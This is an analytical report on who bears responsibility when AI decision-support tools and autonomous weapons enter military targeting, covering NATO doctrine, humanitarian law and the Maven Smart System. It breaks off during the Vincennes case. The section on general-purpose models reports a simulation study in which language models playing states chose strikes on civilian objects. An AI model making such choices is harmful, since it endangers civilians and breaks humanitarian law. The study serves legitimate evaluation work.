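# Responsibility for targeting decisions when autonomous weapons and AI add new actors

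## How targets are chosen and what it means to be responsible

Targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, with which weapon and on whose authority. Most modern forces run it as a repeating cycle in which commanders set aims, staff find and check possible targets, specialists choose weapons, someone with authority approves the strike, a crew carries it out, and analysts judge the result. People at every stage have duties under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians.

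Militaries now use software in most of the targeting cycle. A decision-support system finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide whether to strike. An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator intervening. Private companies write much of this software and contractors update it, so when a strike kills the wrong people, many others besides the pilot and the commander have contributed to it.

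Responsibility for targeting was difficult to assign before AI. Filler points out in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that long-range artillery, strategic bombing and standoff missiles had already put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. These weapons also increased the number of people involved in an attack. A gun crew firing over a ridge depends on an observer it may never meet and on a team that computes the aim. A remotely flown drone has a pilot and a sensor operator, perhaps on another continent, and analysts elsewhere watching the same video. This section therefore begins with a strike that doesn't involve AI.

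### One air strike, step by step

Suppose analysts in an alliance at war suspect that an enemy brigade has moved its command post into a three-storey office building on the edge of a town. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides targeting into six phases, and a training guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has nearly the same six.

In Phase 1, before anyone has looked at the building, NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets, such as the enemy's command network, along with rules of engagement. The commander of the joint force turns these into objectives and a targeting plan, which also names who may approve which strikes. That authority can pass further down the chain of command depending on the kind of target, the weapon and the expected harm to civilians. By the end of this phase, politicians and the commander have decided that command posts are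 worth hitting.

In phase 2, target development, the intelligence analyst has to identify the building, locate it, describe it, and say what it does and why it matters. The evidence might be radio traffic, new antennas on the roof, or staff cars at odd hours. Target specialists (NATO calls them targeteers) then fit the building into a picture of the whole command system to judge whether its loss would hurt the brigade or a reserve headquarters would take over within the hour. The doctrine calls for "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty about the building's function as well as its location.

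The duty of *distinction* requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets this test by its nature, but an office building can meet it only through the enemy's actual or planned use of it. If a building is a military objective because brigade staff work there, it becomes civilian again when they leave. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) stresses that such a status lasts only as long as the facts that justify it.

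The legal adviser reviews the file against these rules and can ask for more intelligence. In a doubtful case, advisers from different allied countries may give different advice on the same file. Under NATO's text, an object normally put to civilian use is presumed not to be contributing to military action, but the United States entered a reservation on the ground that customary law contains no such presumption. A validation board, chaired by the commander or a delegate, then decides whether the building goes on the target list, on a restricted list with conditions attached, or on the no-strike list.

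Phase 3 matches the target with a weapon. Specialists work out which bomb, fuse, angle and hour to use, and certified analysts estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Much of the duty of *precautions* applies at this point, because attackers must take all feasible steps, meaning those practically possible in the circumstances, to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, gives two examples. In the 1991 Gulf War, planners advised pilots to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that a bomb falling short or long would land in the river and not on houses. In Iraq in 2003, US forces tried to bomb cities at night, when the streets were empty. Quéguiner also argues that a force with precision weapons must use them where it practically can, though he concedes that most legal writers leave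 that choice to the attacker.

The commander decides in phase 4. The duty of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The judgement is based on what the decision-maker could reasonably know at the time, and it includes foreseeable indirect harm, such as the loss of a water supply whose controls are in the basement. Several states insist on measuring the advantage of an attack as a whole, which for the office building might mean the whole effort to cut the brigade off from its units. The ICRC accepts this for concerted strikes, provided the "whole" is a finite event with defined limits. No formula determines whether an estimated four civilian deaths would be too many, and NATO's doctrine says that the estimate should aid the commander's judgement, not replace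 it. Once the commander approves the prioritized list, it is a formal order to engage.

In phase 5 the air component writes the order for the mission and a crew flies it. The pilot decides less than anyone involved earlier, but still has some decisions to make. NATO expects those who carry out a strike to apply the law to the facts they have and to those they should reasonably have obtained. Quéguiner discusses an aircrew that is ordered to destroy a supposed command centre and finds that the building displays a protective emblem, such as a red cross. The crew must suspend the attack, report what they see and ask for confirmation. If they receive none, they must call off the attack. The duty to stop an attack can continue after the weapon is released. In April 1999 a NATO pilot who had already fired at a radar in Yugoslavia noticed a church beside it and steered the weapon away to explode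 in the woods.

Phase 6 is assessment. Analysts estimate the physical damage, whether the command post still functions, how the munition performed and what happened to civilians. They then recommend striking again or removing the target from the list. The doctrine also requires staff to keep formal records of decisions and advice, especially in phases 2 and 4, and anyone who later investigates the strike will depend heavily on those records.

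When time is short, for example because the command post is two trucks that stop for forty minutes, the staff switch to what NATO calls dynamic targeting and do the same checks in whatever time there is. Under the doctrine, commanders may have to accept more risk for the most urgent targets. Quéguiner, drawing on Human Rights Watch's study of the 2003 Iraq war, reports that damage estimates worked rather well for planned targets but often failed for those that appeared suddenly.

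### Whom Article 57 binds

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the rules on precautions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack", rather than a single commander, to verify the target, choose the means with care and refrain from a disproportionate attack. It does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack, and Quéguiner takes this duty to cover everyone from the planners to the crew. States outside the treaty, including the United States, are still subject to customary law on the conduct of hostilities. According to the ICRC's legal casebook, customary law applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

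Targeting law has never depended on there being a single decision-maker. Few people who order a strike have seen the target themselves. They rely on intelligence, and Quéguiner concludes that each link in the chain from intelligence to strike has its own level of liability. The intelligence service is responsible for unreliable information. If the information is sound but planners and commanders still decide wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith, they are responsible for that decision.

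States disagree about how far down the chain of command the duties reach. Switzerland accepted Article 57's detailed precautions only for officers commanding a battalion or more, but later withdrew that reservation. Britain declared that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to those with the authority and practical possibility to do so. A talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) applies much the same test to precautions in general.

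Some commentators have gone further and argued that in a large coordinated operation, only those who give the orders should be criminally responsible for disproportionate harm. If the plan is to destroy every bridge over a river, they reason, no single pilot can weigh the advantage of destroying one. Quéguiner accepts that this is hard for the pilot but rejects the conclusion. A tank driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge knows something the planners may not have known, and must at least hold fire and ask. Quéguiner's position is stronger, because the duty to stop is only useful if it binds whoever has the new information and can act on it.

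On 14 April 1999, during the same campaign, NATO aircraft attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times before planners began to doubt that it was military. The planners suspended the operation for more than twenty minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. When they learned that civilian vehicles were mixed in, they called off further attacks. Quéguiner thinks the planners acted properly once they had doubts, but that they may still be liable for not having doubted the target before the first wave of attacks.

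Article 57 does not divide the blame. Suppose the analyst's photograph of the office building was old, the reviewer assumed the analyst had checked the date, the lawyer assumed the reviewer had, and the commander saw a file with every box ticked. This is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each play a small part in an outcome. NATO's doctrine places individual responsibility "at all levels", including government. That is correct, but it gives an investigator no guidance on where to start.

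### Five kinds of responsibility

Suppose that the brigade staff left nine days before the strike and families displaced by the fighting moved in. The bomb hits exactly where the crew aimed it and kills eleven of the displaced people. The question "Who is responsible?" has at least five meanings here, and the answer can depend on which is meant.

| Kind | Who bears it | What someone must show | What follows |
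|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Anyone who took part; philosophers dispute whether organizations can bear it too | The person knew or should have known what they were doing, and had some control over it | Blame, and a duty to explain, apologize or make amends |
| Individual criminal liability | A person who commits, orders or assists a war crime | The prohibited act and the mental element, meaning the intention, knowledge or, for some crimes, recklessness that the crime requires | Trial and punishment |
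| Command responsibility | A military or civilian superior | Subordinates committed crimes, and a superior with effective control over them knew or had reason to know and failed to prevent or punish | Trial and punishment of the superior |
| State responsibility | The state | Conduct attributable to the state breached an international obligation | The state must end the breach and make reparation |
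| Civil liability | A person, company or public body, under national law | Usually a breach of duty or a defective product, which caused the damage | Compensation, unless an immunity blocks the claim |

In the example, a criminal prosecutor may have nobody to charge. No one meant to kill civilians or knew they were there, and carelessness alone is seldom enough for a war crime. Command responsibility does not apply either, because it requires a crime by subordinates. This can surprise people with military experience, who are used to commanders answering for everything. In the US Navy, as Filler describes, a captain asleep in her cabin when her ship negligently collides with another still loses her command. But that is an administrative sanction, and the criminal doctrine with nearly the same name is much narrower.

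A state breaches Article 57 if its forces did not do everything feasible to verify the target, whether or not any individual committed a crime. Quéguiner insists that these precautions are binding and that violating them engages international responsibility. He also says that verification is not an obligation of result. A careful force can therefore make an honest mistake without breaking any rule, in which case the families' legal claim against the state becomes much weaker. They might try a civil suit against the state or a supplier, but would probably face immunities early on.

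Moral responsibility does not follow any of these lines exactly. The analyst who did not check the date of a photograph deserves some blame, and so may the officer who gave that analyst sixty files to finish in a shift. Filler adopts the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that even a justified decision to do harm leaves a "moral remainder" that the person who made it still has to carry. On that view, a commander who took every precaution owes the survivors more than a statement that the strike was lawful.

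Filler also distinguishes traceability from accountability, which discussions of military software tend to merge. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct, from logs and data records, how a system reached an output. Accountability means that a person has to answer for what happened. Good logs may show that the photograph was nine days out of date, and even who opened the file, but someone still has to decide whose job it was to notice.

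### Recommending a target and selecting one

The same strike could also involve decision-support software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates these systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. Current ones learn patterns from data. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes tools that combine satellite images, sensor readings, social media and phone signals into analyses, recommendations and predictions for a person to use.

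Such tools can do some of the work in nearly every phase of NATO's targeting cycle. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists the functions of the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. They include fusing intelligence, spotting and tracking objects, generating and ranking courses of action, matching targets with weapons, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes afterwards. Software could have flagged the antennas on the office roof, proposed the bomb and estimated the deaths, but a person would still have had to order the attack.

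Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one kind of system does not always apply to another, so they discuss tools that process intelligence separately from tools that nominate targets. An analyst using a program that sorts intercepted calls still has to decide what the calls mean, whereas a program that produces a ranked list of buildings to bomb has already done part of the interpretation.

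An autonomous weapon system differs in what happens after a person activates it. In the ICRC's account, its sensors then trigger a strike when something matches a generalized "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not choose the specific target and will probably not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. The weapon does not have to use AI. Mines meet this definition, and so do the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, when they are set to fire by themselves. States agreed on their own characterization in 2026. Most autonomous weapons today engage missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians. Almost all have an operator who watches and can intervene, though mines are the main exception.

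People can stand in three relations to such systems, and each leaves them something different to answer for:

- **Approving.** Nothing happens until a person says yes to a particular target. This is how decision support is supposed to work. The approver can weigh this building, tonight, against everything else they know. If they look at nothing except the software's output, the ICRC says, they have become a rubber stamp.
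- **Supervising.** The system will go ahead unless a person stops it. The supervisor's duty to cancel is real only if there is time to see the problem and a working way to intervene.
- **Merely activating.** A person switches the weapon on for some area and period and cannot affect it afterwards. Every legal judgement has to come before that moment.

In the ICRC's view, each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so that person must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. Filler also places the judgement early, at authorization. When a commander authorizes a system to engage certain categories of target within set parameters, and the system stays within them, the commander has delegated the execution but is still responsible.

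Filler and the ICRC differ over how much a person can foresee. Filler thinks carefully set parameters can keep a weapon acting on the commander's intent. The ICRC doubts this wherever a target's status may change, and wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. That would rule out using them against the office building, whose status depended on who was inside that week. Some military lawyers reject a premise of the ICRC's argument because they read Article 57 as requiring an analysis without specifying whether a human or a machine performs it. Even on that reading, someone would have to judge beforehand that the machine's analysis was good enough for the particular attack, and that person would be among those who plan or decide on it.

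Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons are easy to tell apart by definition, but harder to tell apart when they are part of a network. For example, radars and a surveillance drone might send data to software that spots enemy rocket launchers, ranks them and proposes a loitering munition (a small armed drone that can circle while it waits for a target) for each. An operator studies one launcher on the screen and approves the strike. So far this is decision support. Then jamming cuts the link while the munition is two kilometres away, and its onboard software has to finish the attack, which Wood and colleagues call "last mile targeting". If the munition stays on the launcher the operator chose, the ICRC would not count it as autonomous on that ground, because its definition excludes locking on to a target that a person has already chosen. If the launcher has driven off under the trees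 and the software switches to a similar truck a few hundred metres away, the weapon has selected the target. The operator gave the same approval in both cases and may never find out which target the munition attacked.

The same network can also become autonomous with no change to its hardware. Without the approval step, the software that ranked launchers for an operator picks what the munitions hit. The ICRC's submission mentions weapons that could become autonomous through software updates or changes in military doctrine. An engineer at a company may write the update and a staff officer may rewrite the doctrine months before an operator switches the system on.

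## Developers, data suppliers and companies in the targeting process

Before an operator uses a targeting program, people in the armed forces and at companies have already decided what it can recognize, the confidence level that triggers an alert, and what appears next to each alert on the screen. Few of them will ever hear about a particular strike. The US military's Maven Smart System is one example, although officials have disclosed much more about its speed than about its errors.

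### Who builds and runs Maven

Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, includes software that recognizes objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see those detections alongside other data and act on them. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, stepped in soon afterwards.

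| Organization | Part in Maven | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's digital and AI office | Paid for licences and managed text functions from 2022; took charge of the whole platform under an order of March 2026 | What to buy, who gets access, when to replace a component |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery | Handled imagery work from 2022, including production of the computer-vision models | Which objects the models can find, and in what kind of picture |
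| Palantir | Integrates the data feeds, models and user interface | How detections and strike options appear, and in what order |
| Makers of language models | Anthropic from late 2024; OpenAI and xAI by September 2026 | How the system summarizes documents, answers questions and suggests actions |

Responsibility on the government side has moved more than once. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed the March 2026 order nine days into the bombing of Iran and gave the NGA 30 days to hand over the platform. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's research and engineering branch also took over formal authorization of the platform. The NGA referred questions about the handover to the Pentagon, which declined to answer them. Anyone investigating a strike from the spring of 2026 would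 have to establish which office was in charge at the time. By August the programme had a named director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). In November the digital and AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) quotes experts who urged the office to publish more about itself.

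One engineer's choice can now affect what a great many operators see, because the number of Maven users has grown quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO's own version became fully operational in June, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan), and *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports a Polish contract in November.

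### Requirement, data and training

The people who define a system's purpose are the first to shape its future targets. The Pentagon started Maven because drones and satellites were collecting more images than analysts could review. CSIS cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and a group of companies later developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the corps could match the most efficient US targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, while the Iraq cell had used more than 2,000.

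A requirement framed in those terms makes speed and staff numbers the measure of success. It also fixes which objects the system must detect. If the list includes launchers, tanks and radars but not ambulances, the detector cannot identify an ambulance, however clear the image, and the officer at the screen cannot add the category during an operation. Shoker and Dorsey report in *Testing the Limits* that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians says it developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven. They ask why the military was not already using such tools if they help. The centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025, so fewer people inside the Pentagon now have the job of requesting such tools.

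Next, someone has to collect and label examples. Wikipedia's article *Project Maven* reports that 150,000 images had been labelled by hand by December 2017, with a million expected a month later. Contractors still do this work. Edwards (2026), in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, names two companies that label data for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and for defence programmes.

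A labeller typically draws a box around an object and names it, following somebody else's guide for doubtful cases, such as a launcher under a tarpaulin or a flatbed lorry carrying pipes. If the guide classes any lorry with a long tube on it as a launcher, the detector will learn to flag pipe lorries. The choice of pictures matters just as much, because a detector trained on summer deserts learns little about snow, and one trained on few civilian vehicles gets little practice in telling them from military ones. Information about known sites can also go out of date, as US maps apparently had before the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says it is unclear whether AI played a role in that bombing. The commander sees a label on a screen, but not the guide, pictures or site information behind it.

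Engineers then train the detector by adjusting a very large number of internal values until its output matches the labels. They choose how heavily to penalize a missed launcher compared with a false alarm, and when the result is good enough to stop training. A commander's staff could in principle read the rule that classed a truck as a launcher in the older decision trees that Wood and colleagues describe, but a trained detector contains no such rule. It may have learned the shape of the launcher, its shadow, or the churned mud that happened to surround launchers in the training pictures, and its makers often cannot tell which.

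### Choosing the alert threshold

A detector of this kind gives each object a score, for example between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose the *alert threshold*, the score at which the program raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more launchers but also flags more vehicles that are not launchers.

Suppose a survey of a region picks out 10,000 objects of roughly the right size. Only 200 are launchers, and the other 9,800 are lorries, buses, farm machines and the like. The same detector, at two settings, might perform as follows. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

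| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 180 (90% of 200) | 140 (70% of 200) |
| Other objects flagged | 294 (3% of 9,800) | 49 (0.5% of 9,800) |
| Total alerts | 474 | 189 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 38% | 74% |
| Launchers missed | 20 | 60 |

Only 38% of the detector's alerts are launchers, although it finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags just 3% of other objects. Other objects outnumber launchers by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false alerts than true ones.

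Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one adds 285 alerts, of which only 40 are launchers, so there are about six false alerts for each extra launcher found.

Human reviewers will dismiss many of the false alerts. Even if they dismissed nine in ten and kept all the real ones, which is a generous assumption, about 29 wrong targets would still get through at the looser setting and about five at the stricter one. Reviewers would probably not manage the same rate at both settings, because one analyst working through all the alerts in an eight-hour shift would have about 61 seconds for each of the 474 at the looser setting and 152 seconds for each of the 189 at the stricter one.

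There is no technically correct setting. A commander whose troops are under rocket fire on an empty plain might reasonably want the looser one, because each of the 60 launchers that the detector misses at the stricter setting could fire again that night. On the edge of a town full of delivery lorries, the same commander might insist on the stricter setting. Choosing between them means weighing danger to one's own side against danger to civilians, and under targeting law those who plan or decide on an attack are expected to make that kind of judgement. An engineer who chooses the threshold with the best average result on a test set has made part of that judgement without knowing where the detector will be used.

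Setting the alert threshold is only part of the judgement, because a person can still refuse to fire after an alert. But commanders cannot make that decision about launchers they are never shown. At the stricter setting, 60 launchers go unflagged, and nothing on the screen shows that they are missing. Designers could reduce the problem by letting commanders move the threshold and by displaying the expected errors at each setting. CSIS describes the yellow box that appears around a possible target in Maven, but not the score that triggers the box or who sets that score.

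### Testing and integration

Testers try the detector on pictures that were not used in training, and the result depends heavily on which pictures they choose. Suppose the test set contains 5,000 launchers and 5,000 other vehicles. At the looser setting, the detector flags 4,500 launchers and 150 other vehicles, so 97% of its alerts are right. In the region described above, the figure was 38%. If the enemy then withdraws most of its launchers and leaves 20, the same detector, with no change to its software, flags 18 of them and the same 294 other objects, so fewer than 6% of its alerts are right. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 97%, but a commander who expected that figure in the field would be badly wrong.

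Officials and observers mostly describe Maven's performance in terms of speed. CSIS writes that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. CSIS also says that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this. Casualty totals do not provide error rates either. Shoker and Dorsey cite a count by the monitoring group Airwars of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days, but the total does not show which deaths followed a wrong detection, which followed an outdated record, and which were expected and accepted by planners.

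Shoker and Dorsey want testers to examine the whole system, including the model, its data and interface, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. The threshold example supports this, since a reviewer with one minute per alert may perform differently from one with two and a half minutes. They also discuss a Pentagon claim that the civilian layer and an AI assistant cut the time to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. No outsider has verified the figure, and even if it is right, it doesn't measure accuracy.

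Palantir joins the components together. By 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources, according to reporting by Katrina Manson cited by CSIS. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, sees which aircraft or other weapons could strike it, compares them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the attack. An algorithm can rank the options by criteria its designers chose, and a commander in a hurry is likely to consider the top-ranked option first.

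Integration also lets an error pass from one system to the next. CSIS describes an example from Palantir in which detections from drone sensors go into Maven, where an AI agent analyses them and recommends next steps. If a detection arrives without its confidence score, the agent cannot tell a doubtful identification of a launcher from a certain one. The officer then reads a recommendation based on a label, which was itself derived from the image.

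Bringing data together in one system can also make targeting more accurate. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. An officer who can compare video, radar and intercepted signals in one place has a better chance of noticing that a suspected launcher is actually a lorry carrying pipes. The benefit to civilians depends on whether the armed forces use the time they save to check targets or to strike more of them.

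### Fielding and updates

The people who field the system decide who uses it, how much training they get and what they use it for. The U.S. Army article *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* quotes the official in charge of Maven training as saying the system is "being fielded so fast" that instruction has to catch up. Instructors were developing a standard eight-hour course for operators. Eight hours is probably enough to learn the menus, but it leaves little time to learn how the detectors fail in different terrain, even if the instructors know.

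Military commands can also change what the software is used for without changing its code. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven's new status as a permanent programme could in theory lead forces to conduct targeting directly on it, whereas it had previously only proposed targets for people to review. If that happened, the developers would have tested the tool for a different job from the one it was doing.

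Updates reopen the decisions made at every earlier stage. A new batch of labelled images can improve the detection of one vehicle and worsen that of another. A small change to the score calculation can raise the number of alerts from 189 to 474 even if the threshold stays the same. Stanley told Harper's conference audience that his office pushes out algorithms and that operational users then rework the process to improve it. This is a sensible way to develop software, but the version in use on the day of a strike may differ from the approved version, and investigators will need a record of both.

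The largest publicly known change to Maven's components came during the Iran war. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 US operations in Iran were using Anthropic's products, and that Stanley expected it to take more than a month to begin replacing them. The Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over contract terms. By September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was saying that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven users preferred the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok "way faster".

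Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has said that the Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's AI had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). This may be true of the pace of operations, but it is harder to believe of the errors because, as Scientific American points out, each model fails in its own characteristic ways. An operator who has learned over several months when to distrust one model has to start again with the next. Comparing the old and new models on the same targeting tasks would reveal which mistakes the new ones make, unlike data on speed and user satisfaction.

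### What general-purpose models add

Language models learn from web text, books and computer code, and their makers sell them for almost any purpose. Maven uses them through a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to Klare, commanders could use Maven with Anthropic's Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. An NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision.

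Developers of language models are further removed from a strike than developers of single-purpose targeting tools. The maker of a launcher detector knows that it is for finding launchers. The maker of a language model may know that an armed force is a customer but not whether a particular officer is using the model to summarize a manual or to rank command posts. The officer may not know what texts the model was trained on or which human raters shaped its answers. Shoker and Dorsey note that the raters' backgrounds can introduce subtle biases.

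Several companies can contribute to one decision-support system. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists Defense Llama among US projects of this kind. Meta trained the original model, Scale AI adapted it for military planning, and the armed forces write the prompts. If the system recommends a bad target, the cause could lie with any of the three or in how their work combines.

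Users can also become developers. Palantir's Maven Logic lets people build, test and release language-model functions without writing code. A staff officer could use it to make a tool that scores buildings by how likely they are to house a headquarters, and colleagues in other units could adopt it. The officer would then have chosen the criteria, and perhaps a threshold, for everyone who uses the tool, possibly without doing any of the testing that a supplier would have to do.

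Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, an international lawyer, say that the leading AI companies do not include the law of war or military decision support in the tests that decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. Drinkall tried to design such a test. In 90 simulated crises across three regions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played countries in a conflict, choosing actions over many turns. Drinkall counted attacks on civilian objects and on dual-use objects, which have both civilian and military functions, and gave actions a simulated civilian casualty value based on a measure in military doctrine.

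All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates ranging from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and a casualty value of 28.4, compared with 0.90 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. Across the study, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so testing each model with a single question would have missed much of the problem.

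These numbers do not predict how Maven behaves. Drinkall tested unmodified public models, whereas a military system may have extra training, tighter instructions and a person reviewing each proposal. The models also acted as whole countries rather than as assistants to a targeting staff, and much newer models have since replaced all three. As Drinkall acknowledges, strategic decisions rarely have one correct answer, though deliberately attacking a purely civilian object is a clearer case than most.

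The most useful result is that one model chose almost four times as many civilian strikes as another on the same kind of task. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. In this respect, the procurement official resembles the engineer who sets an alert threshold, except that the engineer can calculate the trade-off. An official who replaces one language model with another because it is faster may be changing the mix of proposed targets without knowing in which direction.

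### Specifications before software

Some will reply that none of this is new, because engineers have always settled part of what a weapon does. The designer of a naval mine chooses the magnetic or acoustic signal that sets it off, and so decides in advance what kinds of ship it can sink. Radar engineers have balanced missed aircraft against false alarms since the Second World War. Few people would say that these engineers took the decision away from the commander. Commanders had a duty to learn what their equipment could do, and on this view they have the same duty now.

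The reply works well for the alert threshold. The table of 474 and 189 alerts could describe an old radar, and a commander who knows the error rates can plan around them. The reply works less well for what a detector has learned. A mine's designer can state the signal that triggers it, while the developer of a trained detector can usually offer only error rates measured on a particular set of pictures. Those rates can rise sharply when the season changes or the enemy starts parking launchers among lorries. Guns also perform differently in heat and wind, but gunners can look up the difference in firing tables.

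A larger difference is that AI systems are updated often. A mine's trigger stays the same after the mine is laid, whereas Maven's users moved from one company's language model to other companies' models within months. General-purpose models weaken the comparison further, because their developers may not know that they will be used in targeting, unlike a manufacturer that sets out to make fuses. Whether any of these suppliers can be prosecuted or sued is a separate question.

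Unlike a mine, software can record and display its own settings. Developers could give a commander something close to a firing table, listing the current threshold, the error rates measured on similar ground, and the date and content of the last update. A commander who ignores that information is responsible in much the same way as a gunner who ignores the wind. A developer that had the information but did not pass it on, or a procurement office that never asked for it, bears a good part of the responsibility for the resulting error.

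## Operators who approve what software proposes

An analyst who builds a case for a target starts with a suspicion and has to collect reasons to strike, while an operator who reviews a software proposal starts with a target that already has a label and a location and has to look for reasons not to strike. Reviewing appeals to armed forces mainly because it is much faster, but it also lets an operator approve a target while knowing very little about it.

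+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that in earlier wars, before the military could bomb a man in his home, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's armed wing, find out where he lived, and establish when he was home. Someone who has done that work knows which evidence was thin because they had to look for more, while a reviewer sees only the conclusion.

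### What a real check needs

In the launcher example above, the looser threshold produced 474 alerts, 294 of them false. Suppose one reviewer rejects 90% of the false alerts and another rejects 40%, and that both approve every real launcher. (These rates are invented too.)

| | Rejects 90% of false alerts | Rejects 40% of false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers approved | 180 | 180 |
| False alerts approved | 29 | 176 |
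| Total approved | 209 | 356 |
| Share of approved targets that are launchers | 86% | 51% |

With either reviewer, an official could truthfully say that a human approved every strike, even though about half the strikes approved by the less careful reviewer would hit something other than a launcher.

The most obvious difference between the two is time. A lone analyst has only about a minute per alert at this setting. But an extra minute helps little if the reviewer has nothing new to look at. A reviewer who sees only the image the detector has already classified, with a box drawn around the suspect vehicle, is rechecking the same evidence. A second picture from another angle, or an intercepted call from the driver, could contradict the detector.

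A reviewer must also know what mistakes the system tends to make. One who knows that this detector mistakes lorries carrying pipes for launchers will look at the load, while one told only that it is "97% accurate" probably won't. Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse, in practice as well as formally. Rejections will become rare if superiors demand an explanation for every rejection but never for an approval.

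Commanders could find out fairly easily whether a check is working. Since 38% of the alerts are launchers, a perfect reviewer would approve 38% of them. The careful reviewer in the table approves 44% and the other approves 75%. A commander who knew the detector's error rate in the region could tell from the 75% approval rate that something was wrong, without re-examining any pictures.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

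On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers, displays and missile control. Its radar tracked the airliner correctly from take-off. The data tapes analysed for the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) show the airliner climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting the code assigned by the control tower.

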